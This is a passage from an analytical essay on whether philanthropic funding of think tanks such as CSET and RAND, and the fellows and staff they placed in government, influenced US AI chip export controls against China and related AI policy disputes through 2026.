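A match between a proposal and a rule is good evidence of influence only if officials would have been unlikely to write the same thing without the proposal. Suppose someone thinks it equally likely that CSET's papers did or did not shape a certain provision. If the provision had a 90 percent chance of appearing with CSET's influence and a 60 percent chance without it, finding it in the rule should raise their estimate only to

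0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.6) = 60 percent.

If a detail had only a 10 percent chance of appearing in the rule without CSET, the estimate would rise to 90 percent. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why an unusual shared detail is stronger evidence of influence than agreement on an obvious point.

Most of these matches are of the weaker kind. "Presumption of denial" is a standard phrase that BIS already used for organisations on the Entity List. Chipmakers moved from flat transistors to upright ones at 16 or 14 nm, so an engineer at BIS might have set the limit there without reading Khan. As for the choice of machines, BIS said in 2023 that it had aimed at "key gateway items" that Chinese organisations needed but China did not make. That is close to Khan's idea of a chokepoint, but anyone who wanted to hold back China's chip industry would probably start with such items.

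Several matches together are stronger evidence than any one of them, but they are not independent, because an official who decided to stop China from making advanced chips would probably think of restricting machines, factories and repairs all at once. Even a very close match would not show who got the idea from whom. The government was already pressing the Dutch over ASML in 2019, so the researchers may have learned from officials as well as the reverse. Khan himself moved into government, so he may have brought the ideas with him without anyone else needing to read the paper.

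The departures rule out the simplest version of the story, in which the government took a think tank's plan and made it law, because the chip ban had to come from somewhere other than CSET's main published proposals. They don't prove a lack of influence, though. A person can help write a policy after changing their mind, or lose an argument over one part of it and win the rest.

The rule's explanation cites no think tank, but this is weak evidence that think tanks had no influence. BIS refers there mainly to laws, its own earlier rules and an assessment by the US intelligence agencies, and an official who had taken an idea from a CSET paper would not have needed to say so. Industry had a formal channel to BIS, which says it consulted its technical advisory committees before issuing the rule. CSET (2019) addressed its January letter on AI exports to Matthew Borman, the deputy assistant secretary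 of commerce in charge of export controls, more than three and a half years before the rule came out. BIS therefore had the chance to learn from CSET, though the letter doesn't show whether it did.

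## What did reporters and senators find about the funding, and what was the reply?

Reporters began covering the foundation's role in the chip controls in May 2023, seven months after the rule came out. Over the next three years, journalists and one senator documented many ties between the foundation's money and the people who made AI policy. But most of what they found concerned either President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which dealt with American developers, or staff who came to Washington too late to work on the October 2022 controls. The critics also disagreed about the money's effect. Some thought it had made the government too hostile to China, some thought it had made the government too lenient with technology companies, and others thought it had made the government too strict with them.

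### Jacobin's charge

In a May 2023 story centred on the chip controls, the socialist magazine Jacobin wrote that public documents showed longtermists had been "key players" in Biden's decision to impose them. Many commentators had attributed the decision to protectionists and opponents of China. According to the magazine, longtermists feared that authoritarian governments would get hold of advanced AI, and had spent years "quietly pressing the White House" to take a harder line.

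The same writer went further in February 2024, claiming in Jacobin's *Effective Altruists Are Stoking Tensions With China* that the controls "gave every indication of being carefully directed" by CSET. The writer argued that White House officials well placed to decide what the controls contained had belonged to CSET, and had written and spoken there about using export rules to hold back Chinese AI.

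The facts behind this are sound, but having former staff in the White House falls well short of directing the policy. An official who has left a think tank answers to the president, and the chip ban went further than CSET's main papers had advised. "Quietly" is also an odd word for researchers who published their proposals and testified to Congress about them, though officials later worked on the policy in secret.

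### Politico on the fellows in Congress

In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was funding the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington* (Lazzaro, 2023) summarised the findings for Fortune. Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, was leading the chamber's work on AI law, and each of his three main allies had a fellow working on AI or a related subject. Senator Richard Blumenthal also had a fellow, who had come straight from OpenAI.

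The fellows came through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a non-profit run by Remco Zwetsloot, who had helped launch CSET. In The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023), Zwetsloot said he got the idea while hiring for CSET. Applicants who knew the technology had no policy experience, which made them risky to hire, and he had few training programmes to send them to. Horizon gives its fellows about ten weeks of part-time training and introduces them to possible hosts. It then funds them to work full time for a host for a year or two, usually on a salary of $105,000. Open Philanthropy set up the programme and gave it almost $3 million for its first class, in 2022.

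Critics told Politico that this network was pushing Washington to concentrate on AI's long-term risks. They feared that Congress would then neglect more immediate rules that would restrict technology companies. Many also saw a conflict of interest. However, the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970, which also allows secondments from universities, lets non-profits pay people who work in Congress or the agencies.

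Zwetsloot replied that the relationship with Open Philanthropy had been "really hands-off" from the start. He said that Horizon took no policy positions, that fellows and hosts decided what to work on, and that Horizon refused money from donors who wanted particular policy outcomes. Horizon also had other donors, including the Lonsdale family's fund. The fellows' projects included technology infrastructure in Africa and Russian biotechnology, and one fellow had helped run the government's free Covid test programme.

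His answer is a good response to the suspicion that a donor was giving the fellows orders, but a weaker one to the worry about selection. A programme that recruits people interested in AI, from a pool the foundation helped create, can change what an office pays attention to without telling anyone what to think. The sums were modest by Washington standards. Horizon spent $2.66 million in its first year as an independent organisation, while five big technology companies spent nearly $69 million on federal lobbying in 2022, about 26 times as much. However, a fellow who works in a senator's office may achieve more per dollar than a lobbyist who has to ask for a meeting.

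Politico's story was mainly about domestic AI rules, not chips. The first fellows finished their year in late 2023, so they must have started at about the time BIS issued the October 2022 controls, too late to help design them. Lazzaro's newsletter mentioned that the government was about to tighten the chip controls, but did not connect this to the fellows.

### Politico on RAND and the executive order

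Biden signed his executive order on AI on 30 October 2023. It told a government standards agency to develop safety standards for AI, and required companies building the most powerful models to report on their training and safety tests. In December Politico's Brendan Bordelon reported that RAND, which by then had large AI grants from Open Philanthropy, had helped to write the order.

DailyAI's *AI think-tank RAND played a key role in drafting Biden's Executive Order* (2023) reports the main objection to this arrangement. Critics thought RAND's ties to effective altruism would skew its research towards extreme dangers, such as AI-designed bioweapons, and away from existing problems, such as racial bias and copyright infringement. They suspected that big technology companies would welcome the distraction. RAND spokesperson Jeffrey Hiday replied that RAND existed to research important topics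 and share its expertise with policymakers.

Politico reported that RAND staff had given the White House "substantial" written drafts, while a RAND spokesperson described the work as initial recommendations for some provisions. The two accounts are similar, since a draft provision is a recommendation already written in legal language. Neither shows how much of RAND's wording the White House kept.

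The Daily Beast's *The AI Doomers Have Infiltrated Washington* reported that effective altruists, including Matheny, had taken senior posts at RAND in recent years, and that people inside the organisation accused it of pushing the movement's agenda.

At an internal meeting in October 2023, Matheny told staff that RAND's analyses had "informed new export controls" and a White House action due the following week, according to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*. The action was evidently the executive order. BIS had announced its revision of the chip controls earlier that month, so Matheny almost certainly meant the revision that closed the A800 gap, not the 2022 rule. He was directly claiming influence on chip policy for a think tank that the foundation was funding. However, the head of a think tank might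 say this to show staff that their work matters, and Matheny did not say in the quoted remarks which analyses BIS had used.

### Senator Cruz's inquiries

In July 2024, Ted Cruz of Texas, the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, wrote to the Commerce Department and three other agencies to ask which of their AI staff had come on secondment from outside organisations. According to the committee's *Sen. Cruz Opens Investigation into Big Tech Funding Salaries*, the agencies had completed more than 100 tasks under the executive order but had hired only 150 people for AI jobs, so Cruz thought outsiders must have done much of the work.

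Cruz named two billionaires, Eric Schmidt and Dustin Moskovitz. Schmidt, who had chaired the National Security Commission on AI, had reportedly used the secondment law to pay for associates in the White House science office. Cruz wrote that Moskovitz was "paying the salaries of his fellows" at the National Security Council, the Defense Department and the Commerce Department.

Cruz's complaint about secrecy was well founded, since agencies do not have to report secondments to the government's personnel office. Axios' *Scoop* (2024) noted that two years earlier, Congress's auditors had seen advantages in the programme but had found that the personnel office did not know how often agencies used it.

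Cruz had less evidence for his conclusion that "large AI technology companies" were steering policy from inside the government. Moskovitz had invested in one such company, Anthropic, but he was not acting for it when his foundation supported Horizon. Cruz also asked only about people carrying out the executive order, not about the chip controls, which the National Security Council and the Commerce Department had produced.

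On 13 September 2024 Cruz wrote to Matheny, the president of RAND. In the letter, published by the Senate Commerce Committee (2024), he accused RAND of playing an "outsized role" in drafting the order. He described the order as a plan to control what Americans could see and share, and linked it to what he called the administration's earlier censorship of social media.

Cruz had good evidence that RAND had helped draft the order. He cited Politico's report and testimony that Jeff Alstott, a RAND official, gave to a Senate subcommittee six weeks before Biden signed it. By Cruz's count, the order adopted all six of Alstott's recommendations. The evidence about the October 2022 controls is less direct, since nobody has yet produced a think tank's draft of them.

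The charge of censorship has much less evidence behind it. Cruz pointed to two government contracts for RAND research on false information and a RAND report on tracking falsehoods in virtual worlds. He also quoted a 2024 RAND paper that suggested basic requirements for how AI platforms moderate content. These show that RAND studied the subject and was open to regulation. But the section of the order he objected to called for safety standards, training records and test results, by his own description. He inferred that officials would use the standards to police speech.

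Cruz's letter also described Matheny as one of five members of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects part of the company's board. Cruz cited Anthropic's September 2023 announcement, *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, which names Matheny as one of the first trustees. But Matheny had left the trust in December 2023, nine months before the letter. He stepped down to prevent possible conflicts with RAND's policy work, according to Anthropic's notice of his departure, which is quoted in the discussion of Stein-Perlman's *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* (2024).

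The mistake doesn't refute Cruz's point. In October 2023, while RAND was helping to write rules for AI companies, its president was a trustee of one of them, Anthropic. Anthropic designed the trust so that its members would have no financial interest in the company, so the conflict was one of loyalty rather than money.

Cruz was also wrong to call Open Philanthropy "the charitable arm of these AI companies", meaning Anthropic and OpenAI. The foundation had given money to OpenAI, and its main funder had invested in Anthropic, but the foundation belonged to neither company. He correctly put its 2023 gifts to RAND at $16 million, the total of the two gifts that Open Philanthropy lists for April and October.

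He missed a closer tie through Luke Muehlhauser, who had announced the foundation's support for CSET in 2019 and sat on Anthropic's board until 2024. The discussion of Stein-Perlman's article also records Muehlhauser's board seat. By mid-2026 the three remaining trustees included Richard Fontaine, who was running CNAS when he joined the trust.

In the letter, Cruz asked Matheny to explain RAND's role in detail and to name everyone there who had worked on the order or advised the government about it. He also asked for the names of staff who had joined from the federal government since the order, and of any whose work at RAND had been paid for by another organisation since January 2021. He also asked about federal grants and contracts for work on AI or false information. The Benton Institute's *Sen Cruz Sounds Alarm Over Industry Role* (2024) counts five questions, one of them about meetings.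 None of the accusations in the letter concerned chips or export controls.

Matheny had until 27 September to reply. If he did, neither RAND nor the committee appears to have published his answer. Republicans won the Senate that November and Cruz became the committee's chairman, but he does not seem to have published findings from either inquiry.

### Nvidia and the "doomers"

In 2025, opponents of chip controls began using the foundation's money as an argument against the controls themselves. The dispute began with a different measure, the AI diffusion rule, which the Biden administration issued in January, a week before leaving office. The rule limited how many advanced chips could go to many countries besides China, and Nvidia immediately attacked it. Fortune's *Nvidia lashes out at Biden administration sweeping last minute export controls* (2025) predicted that the incoming president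 would be either as hawkish as Biden or ready to revoke the rule.

Buchanan, who had helped design the diffusion rule, defended it that April. Combs (2025), in *'Nvidia has done just fine'*, quotes him as saying that if compute is so fundamental to AI, and America and its allies have such an advantage in it, "we should be careful where we send this". The Trump administration scrapped the rule the next month. According to Transformer's *What the GAIN AI Act could mean for chip exports*, Nvidia said the rule had been based on "doomer science fiction". In this dispute, a "doomer" is someone who thinks AI could destroy humanity.

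The company soon used the word against a Republican. In August Senator Jim Banks of Indiana introduced the GAIN AI Act, which would have made chipmakers offer advanced AI chips to American customers before selling them to Chinese ones. The New York Times' *Nvidia comes out swinging as Congress weighs limits on China* (2025) described a lobbying campaign that presented the bill as left-wing paranoia and shocked the Republicans who supported it. Banks called his bill an "America First amendment". Nvidia stood to make as much as $50 billion from selling AI chips to China over the following year.

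Nvidia also argued that the bill would "restrict competition worldwide" in every industry that uses mainstream computing chips, to solve a shortage that did not exist. The Business Standard's *Nvidia chief courts Republicans amid debate over accelerating AI competition* reports that its chief executive, Jensen Huang, supported export controls in general but thought that offering China weakened chips would drive customers away without slowing Beijing down. Tom's Hardware's *U.S. legislators want Nvidia to give American buyers first option* quotes the reply from the bill's supporters that advanced chips were scarce globally, so every one sold abroad was one that American researchers could not use.

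These arguments are about supply and competition, and they aren't wrong just because a company has an interest in the outcome. The word "doomer" doesn't strengthen them, and it hardly fits Banks, who talked about keeping chips from "our enemies".

The complaint about doomers had some basis in fact. In November 2025, the Washington Examiner reported that Banks's office had hosted a Horizon fellow and, during the fellowship, had drafted letters with Senator Elizabeth Warren's office about Nvidia's dealings with China. Horizon's published profiles described another fellow's work "supporting export controls" at the House Foreign Affairs Committee. A third fellow had researched export controls at BIS, including whether they could reduce the combined risks of AI and biology.

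By then, people whose fellowships the foundation had helped fund were working on chip controls in Congress and in the agency that writes them. It is harder to tell whether they changed anything. Banks's office did not answer when the newspaper asked if its fellow had helped with the bill. Tim Stretton of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, saw a conflict of interest in letting fellows write rules that affect their funders. Horizon repeated that it took no positions and that hosts directed the fellows' work. A person close to the institute said the fellows disagreed with each other about export controls, and some had published criticism of effective altruists' more apocalyptic claims. Horizon had placed nine fellows with Republicans in Congress and six with Democrats, so Nvidia's description of a left-wing cause fits it poorly.

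### The "Doomer Industrial Complex"

That same month David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was President Trump's chief adviser on AI, accused a "Doomer Industrial Complex" of turning Americans against the technology. Roytburg (2025), in *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike*, traces the charge to research by Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who has mapped hundreds of groups that want strict regulation of advanced AI or a halt to it. She estimated that a few donors close to effective altruism had given more than $1 billion to study or reduce existential risk from AI. Open Philanthropy was by far the largest donor.

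Sacks called this "propaganda money". As evidence that it worked, he cited a poll in which 83 percent of respondents in China thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms, compared with 39 percent in the United States.

The total may well be right, but it includes technical research as well as advocacy, so not all of it paid for publicity. In the poll, people in the two countries answered differently, but that cannot establish that the grants caused the difference. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, told Roytburg that most people worry about cheating, bias and losing their jobs, which are not the fears the donors talk about. Weiss-Blatt had already disputed the idea of a popular movement, calling the network "a top down one". Open Philanthropy said it supported "thoughtful nonpartisan work" on AI's risks and that the technology had enormous potential for science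 and growth.

Sacks was talking about public opinion and regulation at home and did not mention chips in this exchange, but he was a leading figure in an administration that wanted to sell more of them. On 20 November, ten days after Roytburg's article, Bloomberg Government's *White House Asks Congress to Reject Bill Curbing Nvidia Exports* (2025) reported that officials were lobbying against the GAIN AI Act. Congress left the act out of the annual defence bill. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia lobbies White House and wins loosened AI GPU export control* described this as a possible big win for Nvidia's lobbyists, but less valuable than it looked because China was by then blocking imports of Nvidia's chips.

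The administration's quarrel was increasingly with Anthropic and the people it had hired. *Anthropic emerges as an adversary to Trump's big bill* (Albergotti, 2025) reports that officials at a White House meeting in May 2025 complained that the company was employing former Biden staff, including Chhabra. It also reports that Buchanan was advising the company, which makes him a less detached witness to the thinking of 2022 than his university post suggests. Anthropic also employed people who had worked for Republicans. Sacks later accused the company of keeping liberal staff to "lobby for the old Biden AI agenda", according to the Washington Examiner's *AI giant's lobbyist spending exploded as it clashed with Trump administration*.

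Chhabra openly wanted to preserve the earlier chip policy, though he gave Trump some of the credit for it. In testimony to a House subcommittee, he praised Biden's restrictions and those of Trump's first term, and called for "stringent controls on AI Chips", according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic official to testify on how US can lead on AI*.

### The documents on Buchanan's secondment

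Matheny used the 1970 secondment law to hire Buchanan from CSET to help with AI policy in the White House, according to government records described in the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (April 2026). Georgetown University kept paying his salary and benefits, and the federal government reimbursed the university at the end of each month.

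Because of the repayments, taxpayers bore the cost in Buchanan's case, whereas critics of secondments usually object that a private donor is paying a public official. Cruz had written that agencies used the law to get talent "at no cost". Open Philanthropy's link to Buchanan's White House work was that it had been the main funder of the think tank he came from.

Buchanan told the newspaper that he had followed all legal and ethical rules and "answered only to President Biden and the senior White House staff". He said he had taken leave from his professorship and that Congress had passed the secondment law to bring technical academics into government. Trump had also used it to hire AI experts. Even according to the article, ties to CSET do not prove that CSET or its donors dictated anyone's opinions, since donors often support people who already agree with them.

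It also cited Moskovitz's investment in Anthropic. He was a major investor in the company's $124 million first funding round in early 2021, around when Matheny and Buchanan joined the administration. His stake was reportedly worth about $500 million by 2025, when he transferred it to his charity to avoid the appearance of a conflict of interest.

The dates are mixed evidence for the suspicion that Moskovitz wanted chip controls for profit. CSET had published its main proposals by January 2021, before he invested in Anthropic, so the stake can't explain them. But he held the stake in August 2021, when the foundation made its third AI grant to CSET, and in October 2022, when BIS issued the controls. Anthropic had no product on sale then, though an investor could have expected it to benefit later if Chinese competitors ran short of chips.

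Two statements in the article need correcting. In a passage about sales to China, it quotes Semafor as calling Buchanan "one of the key architects" of the attempt to restrict chip exports. Albergotti, who wrote the Semafor piece, was referring to the AI diffusion rule, so the quotation is not evidence of Buchanan's part in the October 2022 controls.

The article also states that the Trump administration "ultimately rescinded the rule restricting chip exports". The administration rescinded the diffusion rule but kept the controls on China, although it has since allowed some sales, at first in return for 15 percent of the revenue. Critics often confuse four Biden policies that have had very different outcomes.

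| Policy | Date | Whom it affected | Reported part of people from CSET or RAND | What became of it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2022 controls | October 2022 | Buyers in China | Former CSET staff helped to design them | In force, with many changes |
| Revision of the controls | October 2023 | Buyers in China and possible middlemen elsewhere | Matheny said RAND's analyses informed new export controls | In force, with many changes |
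| Executive order on AI | October 2023 | Mainly American AI developers | RAND staff supplied drafts | Trump repealed it in January 2025 |
| AI diffusion rule | January 2025 | Buyers in many countries besides China | Buchanan helped to design it | The Trump administration scrapped it in May 2025 |

### The dispute in 2026

In February Warren said she and Banks would introduce a bill to ban the sale of certain AI chips to China, after Trump approved limited sales. She announced the bill after meeting Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO's Hill blitz boosts China chip ban* (2026). Amodei was openly lobbying for a position his company had held in public for more than a year, though a critic of the funding could see the old network's influence here.

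In June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick imposed export controls on Anthropic itself, in a dispute that led to the company's Fable and Mythos models going offline. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) describes the result as a licensing system that could spread to other AI companies. By then Sacks was stepping back from daily involvement. Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* describes the belief that people were greatly exaggerating AI's dangers as "then common among Trump officials". Its author discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic.

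Huang had not changed his mind by July, when Axios' *Nvidia CEO to Washington* (2026) reported his warning to the administration not to let "science fiction" fears drive policy, because overreaction could slow AI adoption and weaken America's competitive position. Nvidia still needed the government's permission to sell its advanced chips in China.

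## Did the money change the research or the policy?

Critics of Open Philanthropy's part in the chip controls usually claim both that its money distorted CSET's research and that this research caused the policy. Either claim could be true without the other, since a donor can distort research that nobody in government reads, and officials can act on research that would have come out the same under any funder. Testing the first claim requires finding out how CSET chose its people, topics and conclusions, while testing the second requires estimating what the government would have done without CSET.

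### How a donor can matter without giving orders

A CNAS case gives an idea of what direct proof would look like. According to Responsible Statecraft's *Weapons makers, foreign states lavish $32 million on US think tanks*, CNAS received $250,000 in 2016 to write a report on drone exports. Michèle Flournoy, then its chief executive, emailed the ambassador of the United Arab Emirates to ask whether the proposal was "what you had in mind". CNAS later published a report suggesting that American reluctance to sell drones sent buyers, such as the Emirates, to China. Nobody has published similar messages between CSET and Open Philanthropy.

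Most donors can get the conclusions they want by funding people who already agree with them, even if every researcher is sincere. Testing for this at CSET would require comparing what its staff believed before they joined with what similar experts elsewhere believed. There was some selection at the top, since the foundation thought Matheny broadly shared its outlook and Toner had worked for it. But CNAS, which had mostly other donors, also called for controls on chipmaking machines in 2019, so CSET probably didn't reach this conclusion only because of whom the foundation picked.

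A donor can also influence policy by choosing the questions, because even an accurate study of chip factories draws officials' attention to them. The best evidence of this would be a list of the topics that CSET considered and dropped, but it has not published one. CSET's *Funding Policy* says that the centre's agenda comes from policymakers' questions and its own staff's ideas. By that account, the foundation chose the field, and the staff and policymakers chose chips within it. The chip papers were also a small part of the more than 120 reports that CSET had produced by the time of its third AI grant.

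CSET looks most open to criticism for its dependence on one donor. That grant was worth about $13 million a year when the centre had just over 50 full-time staff, or roughly $260,000 a year for each of them. CSET's announcement described the grant as a vote of confidence in its work and "its policy outcomes", which suggests that its leaders thought influence in Washington helped keep the funding coming.

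Dependence on a donor harms research when researchers avoid conclusions that might upset the donor, and the way to find out whether they do is to ask them. Egeland and Pelopidas (2022) did this for nuclear weapons policy in *No such thing as a free donation?*, surveying the funding of 45 leading think tanks and interviewing people about it. They found that effectively all 45 took money from companies or governments with an interest in nuclear weapons, and concluded that such money has "real effects on intellectual freedom". The evidence for an effect comes mainly from the interviews, because the survey included almost no unfunded think tanks for comparison. Nobody seems to have done a similar study of AI policy.

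Finally, a donor can help advance analysts' careers. Preparing people for government was one of CSET's founding goals, and its 2021 announcement listed the National Security Council, the White House science office and Congress among the places where former staff worked. An analyst who wants such a job has a reason to write what future employers will find useful, regardless of who funds the work. Showing that this affected the research would require evidence that supporters of controls got government posts more often than equally qualified doubters. There are too few known cases to establish that, and the administration may have wanted these people for their expertise rather than their opinions.

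Officials have also moved from government to think tanks. Alan Estevez, who ran BIS when it issued the controls, joined CSET's new advisory board in October 2025, according to CSET (2026).

### CSET's rules and its dissenters

CSET names its donors and groups them by size of gift. Many of its peers disclose less. According to Responsible Statecraft, 30 of the top 75 American foreign policy think tanks disclose nothing about their funding. One of them is the American Enterprise Institute, which published the 2026 report calling for tighter limits on ASML.

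CSET's staff must tell their managers about outside interests that overlap with their work. The centre keeps a register of these interests and can take someone off a project. These rules would cover an analyst who owned shares in a chip company, but they are little help when one donor provides most of the funding. Outsiders can't check the register because it is internal. CSET also says that it does not "advocate for policies", although its researchers may assess which actions would help security. That distinction can be thin. Khan's 2021 paper sets out eight options and advises which to try first.

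The published dissent is better evidence of independence than the rules are. Lohn and Musser questioned the growth of compute in January 2022, when Open Philanthropy was by far CSET's largest funder, and the 2023 survey of AI researchers cast doubt on the claim that compute was the main bottleneck. In its annual report for 2023, CSET warned that discussion of compute and AI governance could "drift toward groupthink". Open Philanthropy was funding some of that discussion elsewhere. However, this dissent was mostly about how much compute matters, and none of it opposed controls on chipmaking machines outright.

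I think the strongest evidence against distortion is that CSET's conclusions departed from the foundation's stated views. The foundation had warned in 2019 against the pursuit of technological superiority, and CSET's best-known chip papers explained how to keep China's factories behind. A centre trying to please its donor by repeating those views would have written more about accidents and arms control. But the foundation renewed its support twice after the first chip papers came out, so it evidently didn't object to them, and it may have changed its mind about superiority in the meantime.

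Open Philanthropy does not appear on CSET's list of donors for 2025, which offers a further test. If its money had been sustaining CSET's position, that position should start to shift, but so far it hasn't. A CSET analyst said in late 2025 that China's chipmaking "still lags significantly" because of American and allied equipment controls, and the centre still calls its 2020 paper on AI chips "seminal". But CSET had expected the earlier grants to last into 2025, so it is too early to conclude much from this.

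### Other money in the same debate

Most of RAND's money comes from the government whose policies it studies. RAND's *Consolidated Financial Statements* show that federal agencies supplied 92 percent of its American contract and grant revenue in the year to September 2025. RAND runs four federally funded research centres, three for parts of the military and one for the Department of Homeland Security, according to its *About NSRD*. In the fiscal year that ended a week before the controls, RAND received $356.2 million in revenue, including $62.1 million from the defence secretary's office and other national security agencies, according to InfluenceWatch's *RAND Corporation*. Such a funder has more interest in research that helps it carry out a policy than in research that questions the policy.

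Private gifts to RAND have since grown from $32.7 million in fiscal 2024 (6 percent of its total revenue) to $96.7 million in fiscal 2025 (17 percent). All of Open Philanthropy's AI gifts to RAND since 2023 add up to about 6 percent of its fiscal 2025 revenue. RAND could easily do without them, but the programmes that Matheny funds with them might not be able to.

CNAS took $1.42 million from Pentagon contractors in 2024, the second-highest figure among think tanks that name their donors, according to the Quincy Institute's *Think Tank Funding Tracker Provides Insight into Cheerleading of Iran War* (2026). The Quincy Institute is also a think tank, and argues for a less military foreign policy. Open Philanthropy's first large AI grant to CNAS was worth about $1.7 million a year, and the second is worth about $2.8 million a year. The foundation now gives CNAS more each year for AI policy than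 those contractors gave it in total in 2024. Arms makers may benefit when Washington worries about China, but they have no obvious stake in whether Nvidia can sell chips there.

Chip companies do have that stake, and several fund CSIS. CSIS's *Corporations* lists Qualcomm among donors of $250,000 or more, ASML and Samsung at $100,000 to $249,999, and Nvidia and the Semiconductor Industry Association at $50,000 to $99,999. These gifts are for October 2024 to September 2025, according to CSIS's *Our Donors*.

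CSIS has published work on both sides. *Blocking China's Access to AI Chips Matters to U.S. National Security* supports the controls, while a November 2024 CSIS report on toolmakers advised Washington to limit further controls of its own. That advice suited ASML and Nvidia, and the report came out in the year the donor list covers. If a match between donors' interests and a report's conclusions counts as proof against CSET, it also counts as proof against CSIS. I don't think it proves much in either case, since Nvidia also gives a little to CSET.

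### What the government had already done

The argument that controls were coming anyway starts with Donald Trump's first term, when his officials used export rules against a series of Chinese technology companies.

| Date | Target | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| April 2018 | ZTE, a telecoms company | Ban on buying American parts, lifted in July |
| October 2018 | Fujian Jinhua, a memory chipmaker | Entity List |
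| May 2019 | Huawei | Entity List |
| June 2019 | Sugon and other supercomputer firms | Entity List |
| 2019 | Any Chinese buyer of ASML's EUV machines | The Dutch government withholds the export licence under American pressure |
| May and August 2020 | Huawei | Foreign direct product rule cuts it off from foreign-made chips |
| December 2020 | SMIC | Entity List, with a presumption of denial for items needed only for chips of 10 nm or smaller |

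CSET can't have inspired the first two restrictions, because it didn't exist yet, and Huawei was listed only four months after CSET opened. The SMIC listing came after the papers by Flynn and Khan, but officials had already spent two years restricting Huawei and probably would have noticed China's largest chipmaker without a think tank's help.

The SMIC measure came closest to the later controls because it already targeted advanced manufacturing and set a presumption of denial for license applications. But this stricter policy covered only equipment needed solely for advanced chips, so most chipmaking machines were exempt because they can make both older and newer chips. An official who noticed this gap could have extended the restriction to chips with larger features and then to every advanced factory in China, arriving at much of the October 2022 equipment controls without thinking about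 AI.

The hard line also had political support well before CSET's researchers reached the White House. The worry that American chips would end up in Chinese weapons goes back at least to the Intel ban of 2015. Axios' *Biden ratchets up AI chip war with China* (2024) describes Biden as tightening controls that began under Trump. The Wire China reports that both parties in Congress cheered the October rule and that Republicans wanted more. Carnegie Endowment (2022) that month described the controls as an attempt to settle a long-running debate over whether to damage China's capabilities now or keep American leverage for later.

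### What the earlier measures lacked

None of these measures barred AI chip sales to China as a whole. Until August 2022, Nvidia could sell its A100 to almost any Chinese company that was not on a US restriction list. Two administrations had mostly restricted named firms, and the one country-wide measure covered a machine that only one company makes.

The chip limit in the October rule also shows that its designers had AI training in mind. Simulating a nuclear explosion generally calls for precise arithmetic, with 64 bits per number. Training an AI model can use 16 bits or fewer. At 64 bits the A100 performs 19.5 trillion operations a second, so its score under the rule's formula would be

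19.5 × 64 = 1,248,

about a quarter of the limit of 4,800. The chip reaches the limit only on the less precise arithmetic that AI uses. An official who cared only about weapons simulation would probably have written a different formula, like the one in the rule's separate definition of a supercomputer.

Few people cared about chip controls on China before ChatGPT came out, but former CSET staff held several of the government posts where people did. This is the best evidence that CSET mattered, though it is evidence for the influence of its staff more than its papers, because the main papers had advised against a general ban on chip sales.

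The idea of restricting AI chips may also have reached the White House from a company. *英伟达听证会背后，Anthropic派系的五年围猎* (Sleepy, 2026), a Chinese commentary hostile to Anthropic, reports a claim from a new book by the journalist Kevin Roose that in 2021 Anthropic's co-founders Dario Amodei and Jack Clark wrote a memo recommending limits on exports of Nvidia's processors to China, and gave it to Buchanan. This report is second-hand, so I would not rely on it much, but it is consistent with Carnegie's report that officials informally consulted leading AI companies. If it is true, CSET's papers mattered less to the chip ban, though its former staff would still matter as much, since Buchanan was one of them. He may not have needed persuading, because he had already written in 2020 that policymakers paid too little attention to compute.

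### What would have differed without CSET?

Even without the money, some further controls on China's chip industry seem almost certain. The best argument against this is that the government had let American sales of chipmaking equipment to China grow for years. The Treasury also resisted going as far as the NSC wanted. But by the end of 2019 the National Security Commission and CNAS had both asked for equipment controls, and the SMIC listing shows that officials were willing to act.

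The date is less certain, but my guess is that without CSET the chip controls would have come a year or two later. The main evidence against this is that the launch of Nvidia's H100 and the crisis over Taiwan would have put pressure on any administration in the summer of 2022. But the H100 made controls urgent only for people who already believed that AI chips mattered. Without such people in the White House, the obvious time to restrict the chips would have been 2023, after ChatGPT had made AI familiar to politicians across Washington.

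A one-year delay would have made a limited difference for chips, because Chinese companies spent that year legally buying the A800, which trained models nearly as well as the A100. It probably would have mattered more for chipmaking machines, the half of the rule that CSET had proposed. Chinese factories would have had another year to stock up on American tools, much as they later stocked up on ASML's while the Dutch government hesitated.

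I think the former CSET staff are most likely to have affected the scope of the controls. Without them, the government would probably have added more companies to the Entity List and perhaps banned sales to more supercomputer centres. Extending the controls to every buyer in China required officials who thought compute would decide who led in AI and who were willing to argue with the Treasury about it. The opposing argument is that shell companies had been getting around the lists since 2015, so anyone who took the Chinese army seriously would eventually have abandoned them. That is a good reason to expect a wider ban at some point, but it doesn't explain why the ban covered AI training chips in 2022.

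Later events suggest that the wider ban was not inevitable. Feith recounts that the second Trump administration blocked Nvidia's H20, a chip made for the Chinese market, in April 2025. By July, Sleepy notes, it had decided to let sales resume, though the army was still interested in AI. Nvidia had lobbied hard, and a president who likes deals made the final decision, so the episode provides little evidence about CSET in particular. But it does suggest that the people around a president can affect how far such controls go.

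In technical design, CSET's research would have been most useful for the controls on chipmaking machines. CSET says the National Security Commission and the White House both cited its work, and no other group had published as full an analysis of which tools China could not replace. Without CSET's work, BIS might have relied more on its industry advisers, who had sales to protect, and drawn the limits more narrowly. But the 11 tools BIS added to its list were not the ones Khan had singled out, and the numerical limits for chips seem to come from Nvidia's data sheet. Government engineers could have produced those details themselves, and probably did.

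All of this concerns CSET's effect, which is not quite the same as the effect of the money. Matheny had run the intelligence agencies' research arm, and an incoming president might well have hired him wherever he was working. Buchanan already taught at Georgetown and had published a book on cybersecurity. McGuire, who helped identify the chokepoints, came from the civil service and a publicly funded commission, so people could clearly reach the same policy without a grant from Open Philanthropy. Khan's influence is the most likely to have depended on the foundation, because it paid for the centre where he did his detailed work on the supply chain.

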